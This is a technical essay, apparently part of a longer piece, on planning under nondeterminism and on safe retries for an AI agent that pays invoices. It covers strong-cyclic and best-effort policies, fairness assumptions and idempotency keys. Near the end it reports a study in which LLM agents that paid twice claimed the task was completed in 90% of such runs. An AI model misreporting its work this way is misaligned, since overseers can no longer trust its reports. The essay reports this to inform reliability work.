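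Game theorists have long used this idea, and Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, applied it to games in which the agent cannot force a win. He gives two reasons not to give up. The opponent often only represents what a program does not control, so the real environment may behave randomly or even helpfully. The model may also give the opponent more moves than any real adversary has. Both reasons apply when a designer has listed every conceivable outcome.

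A best-effort policy always exists, and a simple rule produces one:

- From a state in W, follow a strong policy.
- From any other state where success is still possible, follow a weak policy, which has at least one sequence of outcomes that reaches the goal.
- From a state where success is impossible, take any available action.

No policy strictly dominates ours. Suppose another policy succeeds in some environment where ours fails, and consider the first state where they choose different actions. This state cannot be in W, because our policy would then succeed in every environment. Success cannot be impossible from it either, because the other policy would then fail too. So success is possible from this state, but no policy can guarantee it. Some sequence of outcomes therefore makes the other policy fail, and some sequence leads our policy to the goal. Because the two policies take different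 actions, one environment can contain both sequences. Our policy succeeds in that environment and the other fails, so the other policy does not dominate ours.

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot building an arch from blocks that a person can also move. No strong policy exists, because the person can always take the arch apart. A best-effort robot keeps building in case the person helps or leaves it alone. If it ever reaches a state from which it can force success, it does so, a property that *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) emphasises.

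If a strong policy exists from the starting state, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong ones, so a designer can ask for best effort without giving up the guarantee. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that finding a best-effort policy has the same complexity as ordinary synthesis when a logical formula specifies the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues found only a small computational overhead over strong planning in their experiments.

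### FONDANT

FONDANT is a planner that computes both strong and best-effort policies. In the usual planning language, a state is a set of true facts, and goals and preconditions can require facts to be true but never false. So if the agent can force success when facts p and q hold, it can also do so when p, q and r hold. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts that suffice (an antichain, since none contains another), each with an action and a rank. The agent takes the action of the lowest-ranked set whose facts all hold. In a strong policy, the rank falls with every step, so it is an upper bound on the number of steps left.

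Aminof and colleagues tested FONDANT on 222 strong-planning problems from eight domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes per problem. FONDANT found a strong policy for all 213 problems that have one, taking at most 12.2 seconds on each. Of these 213, the established planners PR2 and FOND-SAT solved 204 and 162, respectively. PR2 was often faster on small problems, where FONDANT spends most of its time on preparation. For the nine problems without a strong policy, FONDANT proved within 3.8 seconds that none exists. A designer needs such a proof before settling for less than a strong policy. On these nine, PR2 either ran out of time or ruled out only policies up to a certain complexity, and FOND-SAT always ran out of time.

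The best-effort tests of FONDANT used 47 problems published with BeSyftP, the planner of De Giacomo and colleagues. FONDANT returned an answer for 46 of them and BeSyftP for 34. On the 34 that both answered, FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP took 75, although BeSyftP also handles more complex goals in temporal logic. Of the 46 problems, 36 have a strong policy, 2 cannot be solved, and only the other 8 require a policy that a strong planner would not provide. The results are good evidence of FONDANT's speed, but they provide little evidence about how well best-effort policies perform when success is uncertain.

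### What best effort does not promise

Under this definition, if "paid" is the invoice agent's only goal, policy B is a best-effort policy even though it can pay twice, because it succeeds in an environment where the plain payment works and every keyed payment fails. The cautious policy C is not a best-effort policy, because policy A strictly dominates it. A succeeds wherever C does, and also where the fourth attempt is the first to work.

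This is because the comparison depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, so "paid twice" and "handed to a person" both count as failures. The designer has to compute the unsafe states first and remove the plain payment, which eliminates B. Whether C qualifies then depends on the goal. If handing over counts as success, C is strong and therefore best-effort, while A no longer qualifies because it may keep trying forever.

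Best effort also doesn't take into account how likely success is. Two best-effort policies may succeed with probabilities of 1% and 99%, and the definition doesn't favour the second. Faella considers maximising the probability of success by assuming that the opponent picks outcomes uniformly at random, but notes that this is a much stronger assumption about the opponent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the idea to models in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain. It uses best effort to choose among policies that do equally well in the worst case, which seems a more modest and defensible role.

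In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) studied agents that must reach a goal at the lowest possible cost. They found that a policy no other dominates may risk failure even when it could guarantee success. Suppose that payment and handing over both count as success, that each payment request costs 1 unit and that handing over costs 20. With these costs, Policy A is undominated, because any policy that eventually hands over has a higher total cost than A in an environment where the next attempt would have worked. Yet A may never finish. They therefore add the condition that the agent must force success whenever it can. They prove that a policy meeting both conditions always exists, though it may need memory. Policy C meets both, and its memory is the counter of failed attempts.

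## Guarantee the result when repeated attempts eventually succeed

No policy for the invoice is strong, because an opponent can make every keyed payment fail. Most people would still try again after an error message from the bank and expect to get through eventually. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi wanted planners to produce trial-and-error plans of this kind, such as trying to pick up a block until it works. They required that a plan always be able to end, and that it end only at the goal. *Strong cyclic planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) gives two everyday examples. Hitting a coconut may leave it intact, and adding a card to a house of cards may make it collapse. Nobody can say in advance how many tries either task will take.

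The original formula for such plans, AG EF goal, is slightly too strong. Suppose the agent archives each invoice after paying it, and nobody can reopen an archived invoice. The agent can't get from "archived" back to "paid", so the formula is false even though the agent pays every invoice. D'Ippolito and colleagues use a version that Marco Pistore and Paolo Traverso published in 2001, which requires the goal to stay reachable only until the agent first reaches it. Without the archiving step, the invoice agent stops at "paid", so the two versions agree.

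### Removing actions until only good ones remain

Cimatti and colleagues built an algorithm for strong-cyclic policies into their planner, MBP, and proved that it finds such a policy whenever one exists. Nau (2012) breaks the algorithm into steps in *Planning Based on Model Checking*. It starts with every pair of a state and an action available in that state. A state counts as covered while at least one of its pairs remains.

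1. Remove every pair that has an outcome which is neither a goal nor a covered state.
2. Remove every pair from which the remaining pairs offer no path to a goal.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes. If the starting state is then neither a goal nor covered, no strong-cyclic policy exists.
4. Remove the pairs that bring the agent no closer to a goal, and keep one action for each state.

The invoice domain is too small to need all of this, so we add two actions in "open". The agent can submit the invoice to the overnight batch, and the bank either accepts it or rejects it. A rejected invoice stays open. As before, the only action available from "in batch" is to wait, which may lead to "paid" or "paid twice". The agent can also check its bank balance, which leaves the invoice open.

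| Step | Actions removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, step 1 | plain payment, handing over, waiting in the batch | Each may lead to a final state that is not a goal. |
| First pass, step 2 | none | Each remaining action may lead to "paid" or back to "open", where the keyed payment is available. |
| Second pass, step 1 | submitting to the batch | The state "in batch" has no action left. |
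| Third pass | none | Nothing changes, so the repetition ends. |
| Step 4 | checking the balance | It never brings the agent closer to "paid". |

Only the keyed payment is left, so the program returns policy A. One pass may not be enough, because submitting the batch looks harmless until the program has removed the only action that follows it. The balance check shows why step 4 is necessary. The first three steps don't remove it, because the agent can still pay after checking its balance, but a policy that chose the check every time would never pay.

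As in strong planning, a designer who also has an avoidance requirement should delete the unsafe actions first. Otherwise, the plain payment would remain an option in a domain where the agent can reclaim a duplicate.

Nebel and Mattmüller describe the same calculation with sets of states. The program keeps a set C of candidates, which at first contains every state. In each round it builds a set W, starting from the goal states and adding any state with an action that has at least one outcome in W and all its outcomes in C. When W stops growing, it becomes the new C, and the program starts another round unless C is unchanged. W grows within each round, as in strong planning, while C shrinks from one round to the next, as in avoidance. With n states, there are at most about n rounds with at most about n additions to W in each, so the program makes at most about n² additions in total.

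The policy graph of policy A has a loop from "open" to itself, and "paid" is always one step away. The average number of attempts, N, satisfies N = 1 + 0.1 × N, because the agent always makes one attempt and with probability 0.1 is then back where it started. So N = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Under policy C, the average is nearly identical, because the agent seldom needs a fourth attempt.

### Planning for one outcome at a time

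Newer planners avoid examining the whole domain. They first treat the outcome of each action as the agent's choice, so an action with three outcomes becomes three actions with one outcome each. A classical planner, which handles only deterministic actions, can then search for a sequence of steps to the goal. Classical planners are fast, and researchers have spent decades improving them.

The sequence works only if every action has the outcome the planner assumed, so the program looks for outcomes the policy doesn't yet handle and plans again from the states they lead to. If it finds no plan from one of these states, it forbids every action in the policy that could lead there and plans again from the states where it removed an action. It stops when the policy covers every outcome or when it can find no plan from the starting state. For the invoice, the classical planner might begin with the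 plain payment. The program then finds no plan from "paid twice", so it forbids the plain payment and switches to the keyed payment, whose other outcome leads back to a state the policy already covers.

Nau applies this method to a harbour problem in which delivery from the second parking area may leave the container at a transit point, and moving it on from there may lead to a dead end. The planner first chooses delivery. When it reaches the dead end, it forbids the move that led there, finds no other plan from the transit point, and so also forbids delivery from the second parking area. The final policy takes the container back and tries to park it again. A strong planner would reject this policy because it contains a loop.

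*Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2012) presents PRP, a planner that reduces the computation needed for replanning. Its policy records only the part of a state that matters for the chosen action, so one entry can cover many states. For example, an agent that handles 30 invoices could use the same entry for "invoice 7 is open" whatever has happened to the other 29.

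Replanning usually examines only a small part of the domain, and Nebel and Mattmüller state that it still finds a strong-cyclic policy whenever one exists. But it can waste time if the classical planner keeps choosing routes that can lead to a dead end several steps later, because the program finds each dead end only after building a plan that can lead there.

### What the environment has to be like

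The algorithms check only the shape of the policy graph, but whether the agent reaches the goal also depends on how the environment picks outcomes. D'Ippolito and colleagues show that it isn't enough to require that if the agent takes an action infinitely often, each of its effects occurs infinitely often. In their example, an agent wants two coins to show heads. It flips coin 1, then coin 2, and if it doesn't have two heads, it picks both coins up and starts again.

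Suppose coin 1 shows heads and coin 2 shows tails in the first round, the results are swapped in the second, and the two rounds repeat forever. Each coin shows heads and tails infinitely often, so the environment meets the condition. But the agent never gets two heads in the same round, because coin 2 shows tails whenever coin 1 shows heads. The condition applies to each action separately, so the environment can still coordinate the effects of different actions.

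D'Ippolito and colleagues repair the condition by applying it to each state separately. The agent flips coin 2 infinitely often in the state where coin 1 shows heads, so coin 2 must come up heads infinitely often in that state. The agent succeeds the first time this happens. They call this condition state-strong fairness, which is the same as state-action fairness. A policy meets a requirement under this assumption if all of its state-action fair runs meet the requirement.

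Stochastic fairness instead gives every outcome a positive probability. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) formally defines this probability as depending only on the current state and action. A policy meets a requirement if its runs satisfy it with probability one. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities, because any other positive values would give the same result.

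State-action fairness lets the designer ignore exactly the runs that break its rule. Those runs have a total probability of zero, and stochastic fairness excludes every such set of runs. A policy that works under state-action fairness therefore also works under stochastic fairness, but whether the reverse holds depends on the requirement.

### Why the assumptions agree about reaching a goal

For the plain requirement to reach a goal, the two assumptions accept the same policies. Take a policy that chooses its action from the current state. If it has a finite memory, build the memory into the state, as with policy C's counter. The claim is that the following are either all true or all false:

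1. The policy is strong-cyclic, so a path leads to the goal from every state the agent can reach before the goal.
2. Every state-action fair run reaches the goal.
3. The agent reaches the goal with probability one, whatever the positive probabilities are.

Assume the first statement, and suppose that some fair run never reaches the goal. The policy graph is finite, so the run visits some state s infinitely often. By the first statement, a path leads from s to the goal. The agent takes the same action every time it is in s, so by fairness the run also visits the next state on the path infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each later state on the path, so the run reaches the goal, contradicting the supposition that it never does. The second statement is therefore true.

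For the third statement, let n be the number of states in the graph. From every state, some path reaches the goal in fewer than n steps. Each of these paths has a positive probability, and there are finitely many states, so the smallest of these probabilities, q, is also positive. Wherever the agent is, it reaches the goal within the next n steps with probability at least q. The probability that it has not reached the goal after k blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

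Finally, suppose the first statement is false, so the agent can reach a state from which no path leads to the goal. The second and third statements then fail for the same reasons as when a fail state is reachable, because the agent has a positive probability of reaching this state and a fair run can continue from it.

The proof relies on the probabilities staying the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose instead that the first payment succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, and this product approaches 1/2. The agent would have a positive chance of success at every attempt and still fail forever with probability 1/2. Aminof and colleagues mention changing probabilities as one reason to plan without numbers, but the guarantee doesn't hold for every such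 change. It does hold if the chance of success never drops below a fixed positive minimum, however small.

The agreement also helps with computation. The fairness rule contains a condition for every state, action and outcome, so as a formula it is exponentially longer than a compact description of the domain. D'Ippolito and colleagues replace the formula with a game in which the agent chooses an action and the opponent then decides which of them picks the outcome. The agent wins if the opponent picks outcomes infinitely often, so the opponent can pick any finite number of outcomes but must eventually leave the rest to the agent. Against policy A, the opponent can make a thousand keyed payments fail before the agent picks "paid". Against policy B, the opponent can pick "paid twice" immediately, and the agent loses even if it picks every later outcome. A program can solve this game in time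 proportional to the square of the number of game states.

### Where the assumptions part

Aminof and colleagues show that the two assumptions differ using a domain with three states, l, m and r, and a single action. The action leads from l or r to m, and from m to either l or r. The agent starts in l, and its only policy is to keep taking the action. The goal is to be in l at some moment and again two steps later.

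We can picture m as a moment when a request is waiting, and l and r as the left and right servers that may handle it. The goal is then that the left server handles two requests in a row. Now suppose the servers strictly take turns, which gives the run

l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m, l, …

The agent takes the action in m infinitely often, and both l and r follow infinitely often. The actions in l and r have only one outcome each, so they can't violate fairness, and the run is state-action fair. But r comes two steps after every l, so the agent never meets the goal. Since there is no other policy, the problem has no solution under state-action fairness.

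Under stochastic fairness, the only policy succeeds. Whenever the agent is in l, it has some fixed probability p > 0 of being in l again two steps later. If it isn't, it goes to r and eventually returns to l with probability one, where it has the same chance. The probability of failing k times is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

State-action fairness limits which outcomes can stop occurring but barely constrains their order. Outcomes that take turns, as they do in many real systems, satisfy it. Chance, by contrast, eventually produces every finite pattern that remains possible. The order doesn't matter for reaching a goal state, because a strong-cyclic policy leaves the agent a path to the goal from every state it reaches, but it can matter when the requirement refers to several moments.

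The same thing can happen if a new invoice arrives whenever policy A pays one, and the agent is required to eventually pay some invoice at the first attempt. If every invoice takes exactly two attempts, the keyed payment fails and succeeds infinitely often, so the run is state-action fair but never meets the requirement. With a success probability of 0.9, this pattern is extremely unlikely to last even ten invoices.

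This is also why the equivalence proof had to build the memory into the state. Aminof and colleagues state the equivalence for every finite-state policy, but if fairness applies only to states of the world, a policy with memory can break it. Suppose l has a second action that leads to a goal state g, and the agent takes it only after seeing l twice, two steps apart. The agent reaches g with probability one. But if the servers take turns, it never reaches g, even though the run is state-action fair and the requirement is only to reach g. Once the memory is part of the state, "m, having just come from l" is a separate state, and fairness requires l to follow it infinitely often. This error doesn't change which goals are achievable, because whenever a policy with memory reaches a goal state with probability one, some policy without memory does too. In this example, the agent can take the second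 action the first time it reaches l.

### The algorithms that confused them

Planners usually handle a requirement about several moments by building an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the requirement the agent has met during a run. They combine the automaton with the domain and search for a fair solution in the combined domain. Aminof and colleagues prove that this method is correct under stochastic fairness, because adding the automaton doesn't change the probabilities. The method is incorrect under state-action fairness.

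In the three-state example, the automaton has to record whether the agent was in l one step ago, so the combined domain has separate versions of m for arrivals from l and from r. When the servers take turns, an arrival from l always continues to r. This makes the run unfair in the combined domain, so the planner ignores it and reports that the policy works, although the policy fails on a fair run of the original domain. Choosing a different automaton doesn't solve the problem in general, because Aminof and colleagues give a longer requirement for which every deterministic automaton leads to the same mistake.

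They found the mistake in three published theorems, by Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), and Camacho and McIlraith (2019). All three theorems are true if "fair" means stochastic fairness, so a designer who had random failures in mind can still rely on them. The error matters to a designer who knows only that every outcome keeps recurring, for instance because the outcomes follow a fixed rotation.

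Aminof and colleagues also give a correct algorithm for state-action fairness. It builds an automaton that accepts a run if the run is unfair or meets the requirement, then looks for a policy whose every run the automaton accepts, whatever an opponent does. Because fairness is now part of the requirement, the algorithm checks it using the states of the original domain. The resulting game is harder, and solving it may take longer. For a fixed requirement and a compactly described domain, stochastic fairness needs exponential time, while the best upper bound they give for state-action fairness is nondeterministic exponential time. Researchers in program verification had known since the 1980s that simple fairness rules do not capture chance, but the distinction had not reached planning research.

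### No limit on the number of attempts

A strong-cyclic guarantee sets no limit on how many attempts the agent needs or how long they take. Policy A would still be strong-cyclic if the keyed payment succeeded only one time in a thousand and the agent therefore needed a thousand attempts on average.

The delay can be very long even when each step has a good chance of succeeding. Suppose each card added to a house of cards stays up with probability 1/2 and otherwise brings down the whole house. A house of n cards needs n successes in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 placements on average. A house of 10 cards takes 2,046 placements. A house of 30 takes about 2.1 billion, or 68 years at one card per second, though its policy graph has only 31 states. Both policies succeed with probability one, so a planner would accept both.

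The usual algorithms may choose the slower of two policies. Nebel and Mattmüller measure a state's distance from the goal by the shortest path, which assumes that every action has its best outcome. Their program then chooses an action with at least one outcome closer to the goal. Suppose the agent could also pay through the bank's website, which takes two steps and nearly always works. The keyed payment can succeed in one step, so the program would choose it even if it worked only once in a million attempts. A designer who cares about speed therefore has to supply probabilities, or at least costs, and use a planner that takes them into account.

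The guarantee also does not cover the effects of the attempts themselves. In the model, a failed keyed payment changes nothing, but a real service may charge for every request or block an agent that sends too many.

### A bound of unknown size

State-action fairness allows waits that grow without limit. An environment could make the keyed payment fail once before the first success, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on. Every outcome occurs infinitely often, but no fixed number of attempts is always enough. Finitary fairness excludes such runs because it requires some bound k, though unknown, on how long an outcome can be postponed.

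In *Finitary Fairness*, Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger argue that assuming a bound on how many times in a row a task can be postponed describes real machinery better than ordinary fairness does. For example, if a scheduler, the program that decides which task runs next, uses no randomness and has m memory states, then postponing a task more than m times in a row would return it to an earlier memory state, and it could repeat the same decisions forever. A scheduler of this kind that never postpones a task forever therefore can't postpone one more than m times in a row. Processors that run at different speeds also have a bound, as long as each speed stays between fixed limits.

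The bound simplifies proofs. Alur and Henzinger represent it in the program as a variable that starts at an unknown whole number. For policy A, this variable would fall by one with each failure, so no run could loop forever. In distributed computing, finitary fairness also guarantees that processors communicating without any timing guarantee can reach agreement even if one of them may fail, which is impossible to guarantee under ordinary fairness.

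In the finite domains of planning, however, assuming finitary fairness makes no more policies acceptable. Alur and Henzinger prove that a finite-state program meets a temporal-logic requirement under finitary fairness exactly when it does so under ordinary fairness. If a finite system has a fair run that violates the requirement, it also has one that eventually repeats a loop forever. Such a run has a bound, so it is also finitarily fair. For example, when the servers take turns, neither waits for more than one request, yet the left server never handles two in a row.

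Finitary fairness also does not describe random choice. If a process picks outcomes at random forever, then for every k it will eventually postpone some outcome more than k times in a row, so the run has a bound with probability zero. With a failure probability of 0.1, an agent that keeps paying invoices will get six failures in a row after about 1.1 million payment requests on average, and eventually seven. A designer can rely on a bound if a fixed rotation or a timer causes the failures. If the failures are random, any limit on attempts has some probability of being too low, and the designer has to decide how large a probability to accept.

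## Check whether retrying is safe with real tools

Policy A pays every invoice in the model because a failed keyed payment leaves the invoice open and changes nothing else, and retrying eventually succeeds. A real bank may behave differently, so a designer can ask four questions about the tool before relying on a retry loop.

1. Does a failed attempt leave anything behind? If it can, the side effect belongs in the list of outcomes, and it may be a fail state.
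2. Can the agent find out what its last attempt did? If not, the agent doesn't know which state it is in and can't look up the right action.
3. Do failures come in runs? If they do, three failures in a row are more likely than the failure rate of a single attempt suggests.
4. Does anything limit the number of attempts? With a deadline or a budget, the agent may run out of attempts before it succeeds.

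An unlimited loop like policy A's needs good answers to all four questions. If any answer is bad, the designer has to change the tool, the model or the policy.

### What a timeout hides

Software usually gives up on a request that gets no reply within a set time. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains that the sender then doesn't know whether the server completed the request or whether it is safe to send it again. The request may never have arrived, the server may still be working on it, or the server may have finished but its reply was lost. The invoice agent observes the same thing in all three states, so the domain is no longer fully observable. A second plain payment is harmless if the first request never arrived, but otherwise the bank pays twice.

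*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call as atomic if its response accurately reports what changed. Besides timeouts, it lists three ways in which real calls fail to be atomic: delayed visibility, partial success, and conflicts with a change that someone else has just made. Under delayed visibility, the bank has paid but its list of payments doesn't show it yet, so an agent that checks the list wrongly concludes that the invoice is open. Under partial success, a call that should pay the invoice and record it in the accounts does only one of the two. The model has no state in which only one is done, and an agent that checks only whether an entry exists may mistake an incomplete entry for a finished one.

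Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that if a tool doesn't recognise repeated requests, an agent can't always guarantee exactly one payment by checking whether the first went through and sending another only if it didn't. Suppose a request times out. In one world it never takes effect, and in another it takes effect after a long delay. An agent that is certain to finish the task in the first world must send a second request at some point. If the delay is long enough, the agent will have seen the same things in both worlds by then, so it also sends a second request in the other world and the payment happens twice. An agent that relies on checking can be sure to pay exactly once only if it knows an upper limit on the delay.

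### How much checking helps

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it didn't. The tools were simulated. One task was to activate a customer's account, which includes sending one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The researchers ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in all. They used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and allowed one retry per call. The probability of a timeout rose from 5% at the low fault level to 35% at the high one, and the other faults also became more common.

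| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, without → with wrapper | Successful runs, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| | medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| | high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Record invoice | low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| | medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
| | high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

Duplicates fell in every row, but each rate comes from only 25 runs, so 20% is just five runs. Two of the six reductions, for the customer task at the low and medium levels, narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although the researchers call all six significant in the paper's summary. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the agent without it to retry immediately and never check. A run could also count as a success despite causing a duplicate. At the high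 fault level, the agent with the wrapper succeeded in every run of the customer task but caused a duplicate in a fifth of them.

A separate test on the customer task at the medium level compared three rules. Retrying without checking succeeded 58% of the time and caused duplicates 42% of the time. Those rates were 72% and 28% for checking first and retrying if necessary, and 80% and 20% for checking and never retrying. The test was too small to rank the last two rules, but it showed no benefit from retrying after a check. One possible reason is that the simulated timeouts occurred after the tool had started work, so a retry was often unnecessary.

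Li's study is much larger, with 25,930 runs across nine recent models and six simulated services. It separates faults that an agent can resolve by checking from those it can't. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six most capable models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. Checking could not have helped in the last case because the agent saw no error. These models had an explicit instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed it for six models of varying ability, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% even for faults that a check can resolve.

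A misleading check can be worse than no check. The most capable models duplicated about 30% of the non-repeatable actions they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a person when they had no way to check.

Waiting before the check works if the delay has a known limit. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a rule of waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule of waiting an hour was right in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

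### Idempotency keys

Engineers call the identifier in the invoice agent's keyed payment an idempotency key. Li proves that an agent acts exactly once if it resends the request with the same key until the server confirms, provided the server honours each key at most once. Every copy of the request, including any still in progress, carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and the confirmation shows that one did.

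In Li's experiments, letting agents attach a key to every action that isn't naturally safe to repeat reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries of delayed requests, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule for a single decision. A retry is justified if the key guarantees that it can't have a second effect, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended without effect. A retry that breaks the rule counts as an error even if it does no harm. The paper also reports that a weaker model may choose the wrong key. The prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", the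 model retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 cases. When it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model did so in only 10, used the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two stronger models made no mistakes. It is safer to have ordinary software generate the key once, store it and pass it to every attempt, as AWS's *Idempotency and retries* recommends for programs on Amazon's cloud service.

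How a service handles idempotency keys determines which outcomes belong in the model. According to *Idempotent requests*, documentation from the payment company Stripe, keys in the older version of its interface may expire once they are 24 hours old, and a request that reuses an expired key counts as new. "Paid twice" is therefore a possible outcome of a late retry. The older version also saves the first response to each key, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry. If that response is an error, Policy A would keep receiving it while the key lasts, even after the server had recovered. Retrying with the same key is then safe but useless, and the fairness assumption is false. The agent could retry with a new key, but this is safe only after it has established that the first request had no effect. In the newer version, Stripe tries to complete failed work when a retry arrives.

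An agent can also misread a correct reply. Jena and colleagues recommend that a server answer a repeated request with a conflict error if it is still processing the original. The agent should treat this error as "payment pending", not as another failure. A designer also should not rely on a tool's description of itself. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, a tool can declare that repeating a call is harmless, but this is only a hint, and clients must not trust it unless they trust the server.

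### Failures that come in runs

The calculation that policy C fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 treats the three attempts as independent. Suppose instead that 10% of keyed payments time out, as before, but that a fifth of these timeouts fall on days when the service is down and every payment fails. Outage days then account for 2% of payments. The other timeouts, 8% of all payments, fall on normal days, so the failure rate on a normal day is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. If policy C makes all its attempts on the same day, they all fail with probability

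0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

This is 2.05%, about twenty times the original figure. Over a million invoices, the agent would hand about 20,500 to a person instead of 1,000, but it still wouldn't pay any invoice twice.

Each failure is also evidence of an outage. The first attempt fails with probability 10%, but after one failure the next attempt fails with probability 27%, after two 77%, and after three 98%. More attempts on the same day therefore help little, and even ten would all fail with probability 2%. Making three attempts on different days would bring the probability that all fail back to 0.1% if outages on different days are independent. But the third attempt would come two days after the first, when the key may have expired. The agent would then have to confirm that no earlier payment had gone through. By Li's result, it can rely on that check only if the bank guarantees that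 no request stays pending that long.

Retries can also prolong an outage. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes how a server fault can make many clients fail and then retry at the same time, which overloads the server again. Clients can avoid this by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random amount to each wait.

The fairness assumption can hold even when a tool fails many times in a row, as long as every outage ends, but it doesn't hold if the cause is permanent. For example, if the supplier has closed its account, every attempt will fail, and modeling this as a temporary failure leads to the wrong conclusion that retrying will eventually succeed.

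### Put a limit on the attempts

In *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, Camacho and McIlraith (2016) let the designer label which outcomes are sure to recur if the agent keeps trying. Elevator doors will eventually open if someone keeps pressing the button, but someone who plays the same lottery number forever may never win. The planner looks for a policy that reaches the goal without relying on any outcome that may never occur. If the designer can't guarantee that a keyed payment eventually works, policy A no longer qualifies.

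The labels also exclude policies that succeed only by accident. In one example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to have A on the table. The gripper sometimes drops a block on the table while picking it up. An ordinary strong-cyclic policy can repeatedly pick A up and put it back on B until the gripper drops it. If the drop is labelled as unreliable, the planner has to choose the policy that deliberately puts A on the table.

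A related method, fault-tolerant planning, assumes that at most k errors occur in a run. If k is 2, three attempts at a keyed payment are always enough. Policy C makes the same three attempts but stays within four actions even if more than two errors occur, because its goal is weaker, namely "paid or handed to a person". For actions such as charging a card through a service without keys, AWS recommends switching off automatic retries and making only one attempt.

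The limit has to cover every request that leaves the computer. Many software libraries resend failed requests without notifying the agent. If a library retries each request up to three times, policy C's three attempts can become twelve requests. In Li's experiments, hidden retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

If the last attempt timed out before the handover, the payment may still go through, and a person who also pays the invoice by hand would create the duplicate that the policy was meant to prevent. The agent should therefore pass on the key and say that the outcome is unknown. Models can't be relied on to do this unprompted. In 90% of the runs in which Li's agents caused a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

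### What it costs to undo an attempt

A side effect matters less if the agent can reverse it at low cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) examines whether a policy can return the agent to its state before an action, and at what cost. An action is weakly reversible if, after each outcome, at least one run leads back to that state. It is strongly reversible within a budget if every run leads back without exceeding that budget. Some actions fall in between because the agent can reverse them only by repeated attempts, so no budget is certain to be enough.

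Their example is a shopping agent that has an item in its cart and places the order. Cancelling costs 1 if the item hasn't shipped, and returning it costs 10 if it has. The agent must then search for the item and add it to the cart again, at a cost of 1 each, so restoring the cart costs at least 3 in the first case and 12 in the second. But the item may sell out before the agent can add it, which forces a new search, and this can happen any number of times. The order is therefore reversible under fairness, but the cost of reversing it has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask for human approval before any action without an acceptable limit on that cost.

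They applied their method to 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. It found a finite budget for 383 actions and a reversal by repeated attempts for 506, of which 504 came from a single domain. It proved 158 irreversible and left 813 undecided, so a designer would still have to judge many actions by hand. The model's own caution can't replace these checks, because Li's agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases. The rate for reversible actions was 6.3%, and the difference may be due to chance.

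For the invoice agent, reclaiming a duplicate has a finite budget if the bank reverses payments on request for a fixed fee. If the agent has to keep asking the supplier, reclaiming is another retry loop, and the same four questions apply. A refunded duplicate still counts as paying twice, as it does in Li's study. A company that cares only about money it can't recover can instead make "duplicate not recovered" the fail state. If reclaiming always works and costs at most $50, policy B's one duplicate per thousand invoices would cost at most 5 cents per invoice on average.

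## Set a limit on the probability of failure

If policy B's duplicates cost at most 5 cents per invoice on average, the company may prefer to accept them, but a strict prohibition rules out policy B whatever the cost. A probabilistic guarantee lets the company specify how much risk it will accept. Computing the risk is easy once the designer has the probabilities. Deciding what the limit should cover takes more care, and finding reliable probabilities is hardest.

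### Compute the risk

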